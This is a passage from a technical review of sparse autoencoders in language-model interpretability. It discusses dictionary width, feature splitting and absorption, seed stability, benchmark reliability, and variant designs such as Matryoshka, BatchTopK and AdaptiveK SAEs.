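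The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The unexplained 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Sharing a component with other latents doesn't prove that a latent is only a combination. In full absorption, a violin latent's decoder direction includes the instrument direction, which makes up half of its squared length. A meta-SAE could split that latent into an instrument part and a remainder even if the subject model represents violins as a separate feature. The decomposition is therefore evidence against treating the latent's direction as a basic unit, but the model may still have a basic feature for the same concept.

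Sharing seems to increase with width. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes meta-SAEs trained on BatchTopK dictionaries of several widths, with one meta-latent for every four latents in the dictionary. The share of variance that the meta-SAEs explained rose with width and reached 55% for the widest BatchTopK dictionary. For Matryoshka SAEs, it stayed roughly constant and was 42% at the largest width. Leask and colleagues also reported 55%, but the match is a coincidence, since their meta-SAE had only one meta-latent for every 21 latents.

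*MetaSAEs* (2026) builds this test into training. It trains a dictionary of 20,480 latents together with a meta-SAE of 1,800 latents, and penalises each dictionary latent whose direction the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct. This pushes the dictionary towards directions that don't share parts. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the subject model's own features share parts. If the model's direction for Einstein overlaps with its direction for scientists, the penalty pushes the Einstein latent away from the direction the model actually uses.

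### Wider dictionaries for Llama and Qwen models

Larger models provide more examples but less direct tests. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released TopK SAEs for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B in two widths, about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, both with k = 50. Its case study of layer 15 starts from a latent in the narrower dictionary that fires on historical events harmful to humanity, and collects that latent's closest neighbours in the same dictionary, in an L1 dictionary of the same width and in the wider TopK dictionary.

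All 36 latents in the resulting set concern wars, pandemics, natural disasters or similar threats, with smaller groups for topics such as climate change and financial crises. The least similar pair has a cosine similarity of 0.28. When He and colleagues generated as many random directions as the wider dictionary has latents, the highest similarity between any two was 0.10. This suggests that latents with related meanings point in similar directions in this part of the dictionary. The number of latents isn't evidence of splitting, because the researchers chose to collect 24 from the wider dictionary and six from each of the others.

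The wider SAE has a latent that fires only on Brexit, while its closest counterpart in the narrower SAEs is a general latent for historical movements. He et al. conclude that wider SAEs learn entirely new features. But feature splitting could also replace a general latent with a more specific one. A better test would be to insert the Brexit latent into a narrower SAE and measure the change in reconstruction error.

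*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Qwen3-1.7B. The "millions" are a total across many dictionaries. At the larger width, one SAE for each of three sites in 28 layers already gives 5.5 million latents. On the outputs of attention layers, the wider SAEs preserved the model's predictions less consistently than the narrower ones, even at the same L0. In layer 2, they also explained relatively little of the variance. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that the wider SAEs split stable features into less consistent parts and that absorption makes this worse. That is plausible, but the cause could also be that wide dictionaries are harder to train, and measures of error can't distinguish the two explanations.

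### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

If SAEs found a unique set of features, two SAEs of the same width, trained on the same data, should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with two TopK SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on activations from one layer of Pythia 160M over 8 billion tokens. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize their average similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

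Only 42% of latents were shared between two SAEs trained from different random seeds. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine such SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents still had a clear meaning, including one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A dictionary may therefore lack a latent for a concept because of chance as well as limited width.

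The overlap between seeds fell as dictionaries became wider and as k increased, and rose with longer training. Only 30% of latents were shared between seeds in SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, although these SAEs differed from the others in subject model as well as width. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped much more than TopK SAEs, which helps explain why Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of latents between L1 dictionaries of the same width.

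That figure is a baseline for the stitching results. Between L1 dictionaries of equal width, only 6% of latents would count as novel by the 0.7 threshold, so chance probably accounts for little of the 43% found when the width doubled from 768 to 1,536. TopK dictionaries need the same check, and their baseline could be much higher. A Brexit latent missing from one 32,000-latent dictionary might appear in another trained with a different seed.

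Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied these differences on a larger scale. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64 on layer 7 of GPT-2, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each latent. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of runs. They also compared other activation rules and values of k at the same width:

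| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |

A larger k made TopK SAEs more accurate but less reproducible. Better reproducibility at small k doesn't mean the latents are more correct, because different SAEs can learn the same mistake, such as the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when k was too small.

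Longer training didn't remove the disagreement, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fire less than half as often as stable ones. Removing them also did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. Unstable latents are more likely to respond to surface patterns such as parts of words, capital letters and punctuation.

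Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across seeds, but as a group they covered much the same lower-dimensional part of activation space in each run. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data in 32 dimensions with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in the same two dimensions. The SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost every time, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because different SAEs had divided the same plane in different ways. This resembles the feature manifolds that Michaud and colleagues worry about, though Gerasimov and colleagues caution that it may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

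### One correct granularity or several

One reading of these findings is that a language model has a definite set of features and SAEs have so far failed to recover it. The London boroughs fit this view, since Claude 3 Sonnet can name them all and a wider dictionary would presumably have features for more of them. The stable half of the GPT-2 latents fits too. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 model with random weights, the stable share collapsed, so the stable latents seem to reflect something the model learned. Splitting and disagreement between seeds don't refute this view, because SAEs also make systematic errors on synthetic data, where a true set of features exists by construction.

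Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds agree less as width grows, which would not be expected if wider dictionaries were approaching a canonical set of features. They therefore describe features as useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which can be divided into smaller ones. On this view, width sets the level of detail, and the right level depends on the question. One latent is better than eleven for detecting any mention of San Francisco, but studying how a model answers questions about Alcatraz requires the finer latents. Leask and colleagues likewise recommend trying several widths on the task at hand. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and note that they studied only two models and no very wide SAEs.

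The two readings are compatible if features form hierarchies. A model may represent cities, San Francisco and Alcatraz as separate properties and use all three. The correct set would then include several levels of detail. A standard SAE would have trouble finding that set at any width, because a narrow one lacks the specific features and a wide one tends to absorb the general ones. The evidence that widening a standard SAE won't find the right units is therefore much stronger than the evidence that no such units exist.

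Features that form a manifold, as the days of the week might, may have no correct number of latents. In a preliminary result, Bussmann and Leask found that a weekday latent in their 768-latent dictionary split into latents for individual days in their 49,152-latent dictionary. The weekday latent's direction was close to the average of the individual day latents' directions.

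## Whether wider or sparser dictionaries are more interpretable and useful

Choosing a width for a particular task requires testing something other than reconstruction. Two large sets of experiments do this while varying both width and sparsity. Gao and colleagues scored TopK SAEs of many sizes on one layer of GPT-2 small. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Pythia 160M, then ran eight evaluations on them. These SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents (about 2 to 28 times the hidden size for Gemma) and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. Every SAE trained on the same 500 million tokens, so the wider ones used more compute but had less data per latent. Karvonen and colleagues also scored Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents.

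### Describing latents in words

A dictionary has too many latents for people to examine one by one, so researchers have a language model write an explanation of each latent and then test the explanation. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, GPT-4o-mini reads passages on which a latent fires and describes what they have in common. It then uses its description to predict which of 14 new passages, shown in random order, activate the latent. Ten of these are random, two contain the latent's strongest activations, and two are other passages on which it fires. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a model that answered "no" for every passage would score 71%.

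Scores on this test generally rose with width for every design, and in Gemma Scope they kept rising up to a million latents. A smaller L0 often raised scores too, so wide and sparse dictionaries are the most interpretable by this measure.

However, the test can mislead when latents become narrow. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" has perfect recall because it covers every case in which the latent fires, but low precision because it also covers "bus stop" and "stop sign". It still scored high under an earlier method that depended mostly on recall.

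The 14-passage test has a similar weakness. Suppose one random passage in 50 contains "stop", and one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "can't". The broad explanation classifies all four activating passages correctly and misclassifies, on average, about 0.2 of the ten random ones, so its expected score is almost 99%. Yet the latent fires on only 10% of the words where the explanation predicts it will.

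Gao and colleagues expect this failure to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. If GPT-4o-mini described a violin latent as "musical instruments", the description would lose few points on random passages, because they seldom mention instruments. Testing it on passages about pianos would reveal the mistake. Higher scores for wider dictionaries are therefore weak evidence that the explanations capture the extra detail.

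A latent can also have a clear description without reflecting anything the model learned. As a control, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 latents on Pythia 1B and on a copy of it with random weights. The explanation scores were only slightly lower for the random copy, although its SAEs did much worse at detecting known concepts.

### Explanations made of token patterns

To measure precision with little compute, Gao and colleagues used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a method that explains a latent as a set of token patterns. For each passage on which the latent fires, the method finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces individual tokens with padding to see which ones don't matter, and turns those into wildcards. It builds the patterns from up to 16 activations. Recall is the share of another 16 activations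 that the patterns match, and precision is the share of matches on which the latent fires.

Latents were easiest to explain in dictionaries with more latents and a smaller k. The one exception was an SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 512, which also did well. But a quarter of its latents are active on each token, and it is trivial to predict when a latent fires if it fires almost everywhere.

Explanations based on token patterns favour latents tied to particular words. A latent that fires only on "short" is easy to explain with such patterns, while one that fires on sarcasm is nearly impossible to explain. Part of the advantage of wide, sparse dictionaries may come from having more word-specific latents, which does not necessarily make them more useful.

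Gao and colleagues also tested how much of the model's behaviour the patterns account for. They replaced every latent's activation with the value its patterns predicted, then ran GPT-2 on the decoded result. This tests interpretability and reconstruction together, because latents that are clear but explain little of the activation score badly. Larger and sparser dictionaries gave the lowest loss. The best result beat a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone, but the patterns left most of what the SAE had reconstructed unexplained.

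### Detecting known concepts with a single latent

Gao and colleagues probed single latents on 61 yes-or-no tasks, including recognising a language, a person's occupation or a news topic. For each task, they fitted a one-variable logistic classifier to every latent and recorded the lowest prediction loss. The classifier uses the latent's score before TopK, so a latent can do well even on inputs where it isn't among the top k.

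More latents generally improved probing results, though a wider dictionary also has more candidate latents to select from. As k rose, results first improved and then got worse, clearly so at k = 512, where GPT-2 small's SAEs learn dense solutions. The largest SAE for GPT-4 had to train on about 10 billion tokens before latents for the probed concepts started to develop, so short training alone can make a very wide dictionary look poor on this test.

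For each of 35 tasks, Karvonen and colleagues selected the latent whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. All their Gemma SAEs did much better than individual entries of the activation vector, which reached an accuracy of 0.65. But the SAEs' scores differed little across widths or L0s. Moderate L0s tended to do best, but the highest scores came from ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, a design that did badly on most other tests.

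Small differences in these scores may also be noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reruns the evaluations on one Gemma Scope SAE with five random seeds. It estimates that a single run of each of two SAEs can distinguish them only if their one-latent accuracies differ by at least 0.035. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets and a better-tuned classifier, lowers this threshold to 0.004.

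The paper also checks probing against the synthetic features of *SynthSAEBench*. Probing scores were higher for SAEs whose decoder directions better matched the true features, but were less closely related to whether latents fired on the right inputs. A classifier can set its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that fires weakly on many irrelevant inputs doesn't lower the score. Probing can therefore favour a larger L0 than is best for a researcher who treats any activation as a detection. This may help explain why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the best probing performance at an L0 of about 200, well above the best values in the spelling experiments below.

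### Missing cases in a spelling task

Absorption is difficult to measure for most concepts because nobody has a complete list of the inputs on which a latent should fire. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues avoided this problem by studying first letters, which are known for every word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. For each letter, they trained a logistic classifier on the activations at the new word. In each Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 or 65,000 latents, they took the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the classifier's direction and measured how well it detected the letter.

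No SAE matched the classifiers. With a small L0, the latents had high precision but low recall, so they rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. A large L0 had the opposite effect. The average F1, which combines precision and recall, was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues caution against treating these values as optimal, since the results varied between letters.

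One latent in a layer 3 SAE shows how the misses happen. It looks like a detector for words starting with S and has an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead. That latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S classifier, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

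To test whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero. This hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. When they removed the S component from the latent's direction and repeated the test, the effect almost vanished, so the model had been getting the letter from the "short" latent.

A missed word doesn't always indicate absorption. One SAE has separate latents for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", which is ordinary feature splitting and easy to notice. Chanin and colleagues therefore let the classifier use more latents, one at a time, and counted an added latent as part of a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. They then looked for words on which all the split latents were silent but the original classifier was right. They counted absorption if zeroing one latent hurt the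 model's spelling much more than zeroing any other, and that latent's direction was at least slightly similar to the classifier's. The absorption rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{words with absorption}}{\text{words the classifier gets right}}$$

The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a smaller L0. Absorption also occurred in the L1 SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The true rate is probably higher than measured, because the test misses cases where the main latent still fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the letter's identity away from the word's own token.

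Changing the size of the SAE didn't remove absorption, because the hierarchy that causes it, such as "short" always starting with S, doesn't depend on width. A larger L0 reduces absorption, but in this task it also lowers precision.

Karvonen and colleagues adapted the measure to include partial absorption and every layer. They calculated what share of the first-letter direction in the reconstruction came from latents other than the main ones, rather than zeroing latents. Absorption by this measure also got worse with width in almost every design they trained, and in Gemma Scope up to a million latents. It was lower at larger L0.

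Spelling may be an unusually bad case, since every word has a first letter and many common words have their own latents, so a rate measured on it doesn't carry over directly to a concept such as deception. But deception also has many specific forms. A researcher monitoring for it with a single latent would have the same problem of missing cases without noticing, and would have no list of cases to check against.

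### How many outputs a latent affects

A latent may fire in a clear context yet have a confusing effect on the subject model. Gao and colleagues guessed that natural features affect only a few predictions, and measured this by ablation. They set one active latent to zero and recorded how the model's score for every word in its vocabulary changed, at that token and later ones, over 16 positions. After subtracting the median change at each position, they calculated

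$$\left(\frac{\lVert v \rVert_1}{\lVert v \rVert_2}\right)^2$$

where v is the list of all the changes. If m of them are equally large and the rest are zero, the result is m, so the formula estimates how many predictions the latent affects. They divided it by the length of the list to get a fraction.

The effects became sparser with more latents and with a larger k, until the trend reversed at k = 512. The benefit of a larger k contrasts with the result for token patterns. A possible reason is that at small k each latent has to represent several properties at once, so removing it disturbs many unrelated predictions.

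Each latent affected 10% to 14% of the token scores, compared with 60% for a single entry of the activation vector. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 and 16 positions, 10% is about 80,000 scores, so the latents' effects are more focused than those of the raw activation entries but still broad in absolute terms.

### Removing and editing information

Several tests in *SAEBench* measure how well a researcher can remove one kind of information and leave the rest intact. In the unlearning test, the researcher selects 10 or 20 latents that fire often on biology texts and rarely on ordinary ones, and forces them to negative values whenever they activate. A good result is a large drop in accuracy on questions about dangerous biology with almost no loss in other subjects. For the Gemma Scope autoencoders, the unlearning score depended heavily on the layer, and at the last layer tested in each model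 it was close to zero at every width.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained to distinguish professors from nurses on texts where all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The researcher zeroes the latents most closely related to gender and checks how much this improves the classifier on balanced data. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several professions. Zeroing the latents for dentists should damage only the dentist classifier.

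Both scores fell with width in Gemma Scope, and SCR also fell in most of the designs that Karvonen and colleagues trained. They suspect that feature splitting or absorption is the cause. If a wide dictionary spreads gender over more latents, zeroing the 20 most relevant ones removes less of it. They also zeroed up to 500 latents to see whether a larger set would compensate, but the wider dictionaries still did worse for most designs.

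The explanation is plausible, but later tests make the scores hard to trust. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* applies SCR to trained SAEs and a perfect synthetic dictionary. Even with only ten latents zeroed, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect dictionary. With 50 or more zeroed, dictionaries closer to the true features tended to get lower SCR scores. TPP scores with ten latents zeroed were unrelated to how well decoder directions matched the true ones. On Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when 500 latents were zeroed, as if training made the SAEs worse. Lower scores for wider dictionaries are therefore poor evidence that removal works less well in them. The absorption measurements support the same concern more directly.

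RAVEL tests editing by copying latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checking whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at making the intended change and at leaving other facts alone. Karvonen and colleagues found the best RAVEL and TPP scores at an L0 above 400, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. They suggest that a smaller L0 forces several concepts into each active latent, which is consistent with the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on synthetic data.

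The RAVEL result deserves more weight than the TPP result because RAVEL's combined score hardly changed between random seeds and could distinguish between similar SAEs. No synthetic test has checked the score, though, because RAVEL needs a real language model to edit. The method also learns from examples which latents to copy, so it may benefit from more active latents, even if a person would find them harder to understand.

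### What reconstruction error predicts

If low reconstruction error predicted good results on all these tests, researchers could choose width and k from error curves alone. The trends that Karvonen and colleagues found don't support this:

| Test | Wider dictionary | Larger L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, by downstream loss | Better | Better |
| Automatic explanations | Better | Often worse |
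| One-latent probing | Little difference | Best at moderate L0 |
| Absorption | Worse | Better |
| SCR | Worse in most designs | Best at moderate L0 |
| TPP | Worse in Gemma Scope | Better |

Reconstruction is the only measure that improves with both width and L0. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. That range depends on how much weight a researcher gives each test, and the tests include SCR and TPP, which later turned out to be unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues also found different patterns for the supervised tests on Pythia 160M, possibly because such a small model represents professions and spelling less well.

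At similar L0, designs with better reconstruction sometimes, but not always, do better on other tests. ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstruction and also did worst on absorption and several other tests, so a large difference in reconstruction error can be informative, but smaller differences often aren't. Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better than p-annealing SAEs but had more absorption, and Matryoshka SAEs did well on absorption despite mediocre reconstruction.

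Other tests don't agree closely either. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* compares how different scores rank the same SAEs. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for four SAEs that differed in design and k. It was only 0.08 for four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one training setting, so the rankings were almost unrelated. Reconstruction error separated SAEs more clearly than any other measure, but it doesn't measure how useful a dictionary is.

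### Comparisons with simpler methods

These tests compare SAEs with one another. A researcher with a practical task also needs to know whether any SAE beats a simpler method. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations from 2025 in which SAEs generally did not.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained one classifier on Gemma 2 9B's activations and another on an SAE's latents. The SAE classifier did no better, even when examples were scarce, labels were noisy or one class was much rarer than the other. Wu and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B to test how well different methods detect 500 concepts in generated texts. Four simpler methods beat the SAE, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model.

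Wu and colleagues also tested steering, which means changing a model's output towards a chosen concept. To steer with an SAE, they found the latent that best predicted the concept and increased its activation while the model answered. A language model judged whether the answer was fluent, relevant to the user's request and about the concept. Putting the concept in the prompt and fine-tuning the model on suitable answers both worked better than steering with the SAE.

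For detection, Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE discards some of the information in the activation vector. A wider dictionary or a larger k can reduce this loss, but the latents cannot contain more information than the vector they come from. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for evidence that SAEs could still help by presenting the information in a form that is easier to learn from, which should matter most when examples are scarce, but didn't find any. Widening the dictionary is therefore unlikely to make SAEs the best detectors of concepts for which a researcher already has labelled examples.

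After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority. In all these tasks, however, the researcher specifies the concept in advance. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when the concept is unknown, because they produce a list of candidates that no classifier or prompt can supply. In one of their examples, researchers used SAE latents to find which properties of news headlines predict how much attention readers give them. In another, researchers traced the concepts a language model represents while it completes a poem or adds two numbers. Peng and colleagues also mention newer methods that do better on known concepts, especially when cost matters.

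A wider dictionary is more likely to give a concept its own latent, which makes the concept easier to find in this kind of search. But it may also split a broad property that predicts the outcome into dozens of narrow latents. Each one may then predict the outcome only weakly, and the researcher may overlook the property they share.

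## Training methods that change the trade-off

Widening a standard SAE to reach rarer concepts increases absorption and takes more compute, and a fixed k gives a simple token as many latents as a complicated one. Each problem comes from a particular constraint in the training method, so a different method may avoid it. But the experiments with known features show that a method can lower the error at a given k without finding better features.

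### Nested dictionaries

A researcher normally has to choose one width, and with it one level of detail. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, avoid that choice by training dictionaries of several sizes inside one another. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues number the latents and choose a set M of sizes, the largest of which is the full width. The loss is

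$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - \Big(b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i w_i\Big) \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

where wᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, b is the SAE's offset, and the last term is the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. The SAE selects its active latents once, from the whole dictionary, and each reconstruction in the sum uses only the active ones among the first m. With sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, latent 1,000 contributes to all five reconstructions and latent 50,000 only to the last. The early latents have to describe every vector reasonably well by themselves, which favours general properties.

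The sum also penalizes absorption. Suppose the instrument latent is among the first 2,048, the violin latent is in the last group, and their features have perpendicular directions of length 1. If the violin latent absorbs the instrument direction, the instrument latent stays off for violins. The four smaller dictionaries then reconstruct none of the violin's vector, and the squared error of each rises from 1 to 2. In a standard SAE, absorption adds no error and frees an active latent. Here it adds 4 to the loss on every violin token, so it lowers the total loss only if the freed latent reduces the loss by more than that. The incentive for absorption remains when both latents are in the same group, because every reconstruction then includes both or neither.

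Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" but also kept a general latent that still fired on both names.

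They then trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with BatchTopK SAEs of the same width. At an L0 of 40, the first-letter spelling test gave very different results for the two designs:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

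At larger L0s, the two designs also had a similar effect on the subject model's predictions. Matryoshka training with five sizes took about 50% longer. As the width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most scores of the Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed the same, while those of other designs often fell. The Matryoshka SAEs also had the best scores for removing spurious correlations and for targeted removal, but these two tests later proved hard to trust.

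Researchers can adjust how much reconstruction they give up. When Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues gave the larger dictionaries more weight in the sum, the damage to predictions fell to about the BatchTopK level, but absorption got worse. Using three sizes instead of five had a similar effect. Ten sizes reduced absorption slightly further but made the model's predictions and the explanation scores much worse.

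Part of the lost accuracy may come from how the SAE uses its active latents. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, the first 2,304 latents accounted for 22 of the 32 active on an average token, leaving ten to represent finer detail. The average latent in that first group therefore fired about once in 105 tokens, compared with about once in 3,500 for the rest.

The smallest dictionary is also narrow enough to mix correlated features, as Chanin and colleagues found in ordinary narrow SAEs. The larger dictionaries may counteract this, since their errors also train the early latents. When Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues stopped those errors from training the early latents, absorption fell at small L0s, but probing results got worse and the damage to predictions increased.

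### One dictionary cut to several sizes

Nested training can also save compute, because a researcher who needs several widths can train one SAE and use part of it. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard compare it with a simpler approach, which is to train an ordinary TopK SAE, rank its latents by their mean squared activation, and keep only the first g. They call g the granularity, though here it means a number of latents and not how specific they are. For the pruned SAEs, they fitted

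$$L(n,k,g) = \exp\big(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \beta_g \ln g + \gamma_n \ln k \ln n + \gamma_g \ln k \ln g\big) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k)$$

with α = −3.60, β_k = 0.69, β_n = 0.19, β_g = 0.08, γ_n = 0.02, γ_g = −0.10, ζ = −2.13 and η = −0.13. At k = 128, these values give the following errors:

| Latents trained (n) | Latents kept (g) | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 16,384 | 0.31 |
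| 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.27 |
| 65,536 | 16,384 | 0.43 |

In direct measurements, the best 16,384 latents of the wide SAE did better than an SAE trained at that width. The law predicts the opposite, that a quarter of a wide dictionary reconstructs worse than a whole dictionary of that size, so it is a poor guide to whether pruning is worthwhile. Feature splitting could explain the predicted loss, since a wide SAE spreads a general property over several latents and pruning removes some of them. The measurements do show some of this dilution, because the best 16,384 latents of an SAE with 32,768 did better still.

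Matryoshka SAEs had a lower error than pruned SAEs at every number of latents kept, but each training step took about 1.25 times as long. Their latents were also less interpretable than those of ordinary TopK SAEs, measured by how well a language model could predict activations from explanations. Within a Matryoshka SAE, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.74 for the innermost latents and 0.57 at the largest size. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues did not find Matryoshka latents less interpretable than BatchTopK latents. They used a different layer, activation rule and scoring method, and trained on 500 million tokens instead of 50 million, so it is unclear what caused the difference.

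### Letting the number of active latents vary

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active latents per token, at k. For a batch of B tokens, it keeps the kB largest latent scores across all tokens and sets the rest to zero.

For example, suppose one token has latent scores of 3.1, 2.2, 1.7 and 0.4, and another has scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With k = 2, TopK keeps the two largest scores for each token, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, three from the first token and one from the second. If the decoder directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and the scores equal the true strengths, leaving out a latent adds the square of its score to the error. The total squared error is then 3.10 with TopK and 0.30 with BatchTopK, although both keep four scores.

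*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which act as a penalty on each additional active latent. TopK in effect sets a separate penalty for each token, so it may keep a nearly useless latent on one token while leaving out an important one on another. BatchTopK sets a single penalty for the whole batch.

A token's active latents would then depend on the other tokens in its batch, which is inconvenient after training. Researchers therefore replace the ranking with a fixed threshold estimated during training, and a latent fires whenever its score exceeds that threshold. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, this turns the SAE into a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents. The method adds almost no computation and is still in use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies how long features last across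 tokens, uses it for every SAE.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda report that BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK at the same average sparsity. They didn't test directly whether people find the latents interpretable, but expected little change because the designs are so similar. BatchTopK doesn't remove the causes of absorption. Absorbing an instrument latent still frees an active slot, which the SAE can now use on any token in the batch.

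AdaptiveK uses a separate estimate of how complex the text is. Yao and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK Sparse Autoencoders*, had GPT-4.1-mini rate 250,000 passages from 0 to 10 on properties such as vocabulary, sentence structure and density of concepts. They then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the subject model's activation at the last token of each passage. On Pythia 70M, the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. The SAE converts the predicted rating c into a number of active latents:

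$$k(c) = 20 + \frac{300}{1 + e^{-0.6\,(c-5)}}$$

A passage with a predicted rating of 3.18 gets 95 active latents, and one with 9.19 gets 298. This version of the formula reproduces the examples Yao and Du list. The version printed in the paper first rescales the rating to between 0 and 1, which would limit k to between 148 and 192 at the same steepness of 0.6.

Training starts with the probe alone. The SAE then trains for 90% of the steps with the probe frozen, and the two train together for the rest. Yao and Du trained AdaptiveK SAEs with 16,384 latents on eight language models of up to 14 billion parameters. At equal sparsity, these SAEs had lower error than seven other designs, including TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Yao and Du present the method as a way to avoid training a separate SAE for each k, although a researcher still has to choose the limits of 20 and 320.

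The main weakness of the comparison is how little training the SAEs received. Each passage provided one activation vector, so there were only 250,000 vectors and about 122 training steps. The other designs had the same data, but a design that learns quickly can perform best at this stage without being better after full training. The main experiments also varied k between passages and used only their last tokens, so they provide little evidence on whether the probe can divide active latents well between the tokens of one passage.

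Yao and Du also found less absorption in AdaptiveK than in the *SAEBench* SAEs, which they consider especially impressive because the *SAEBench* SAEs had 2,000 times as much training data. But AdaptiveK's limited training could also explain the result. Absorption requires specific latents, such as the one for the word "short", and an SAE may not have learned many of these after 122 steps. Only a comparison after equal training could show whether the allocation rule reduces absorption.

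### Routing between small SAEs

Switch SAEs avoid scoring every latent on every token, which is what makes great width expensive. They divide the dictionary among N smaller SAEs, called experts, and use only one for each token. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, add a small network, the router, that gives each expert a probability:

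$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\mathrm{router}}(x - b_{\mathrm{router}})\big)$$

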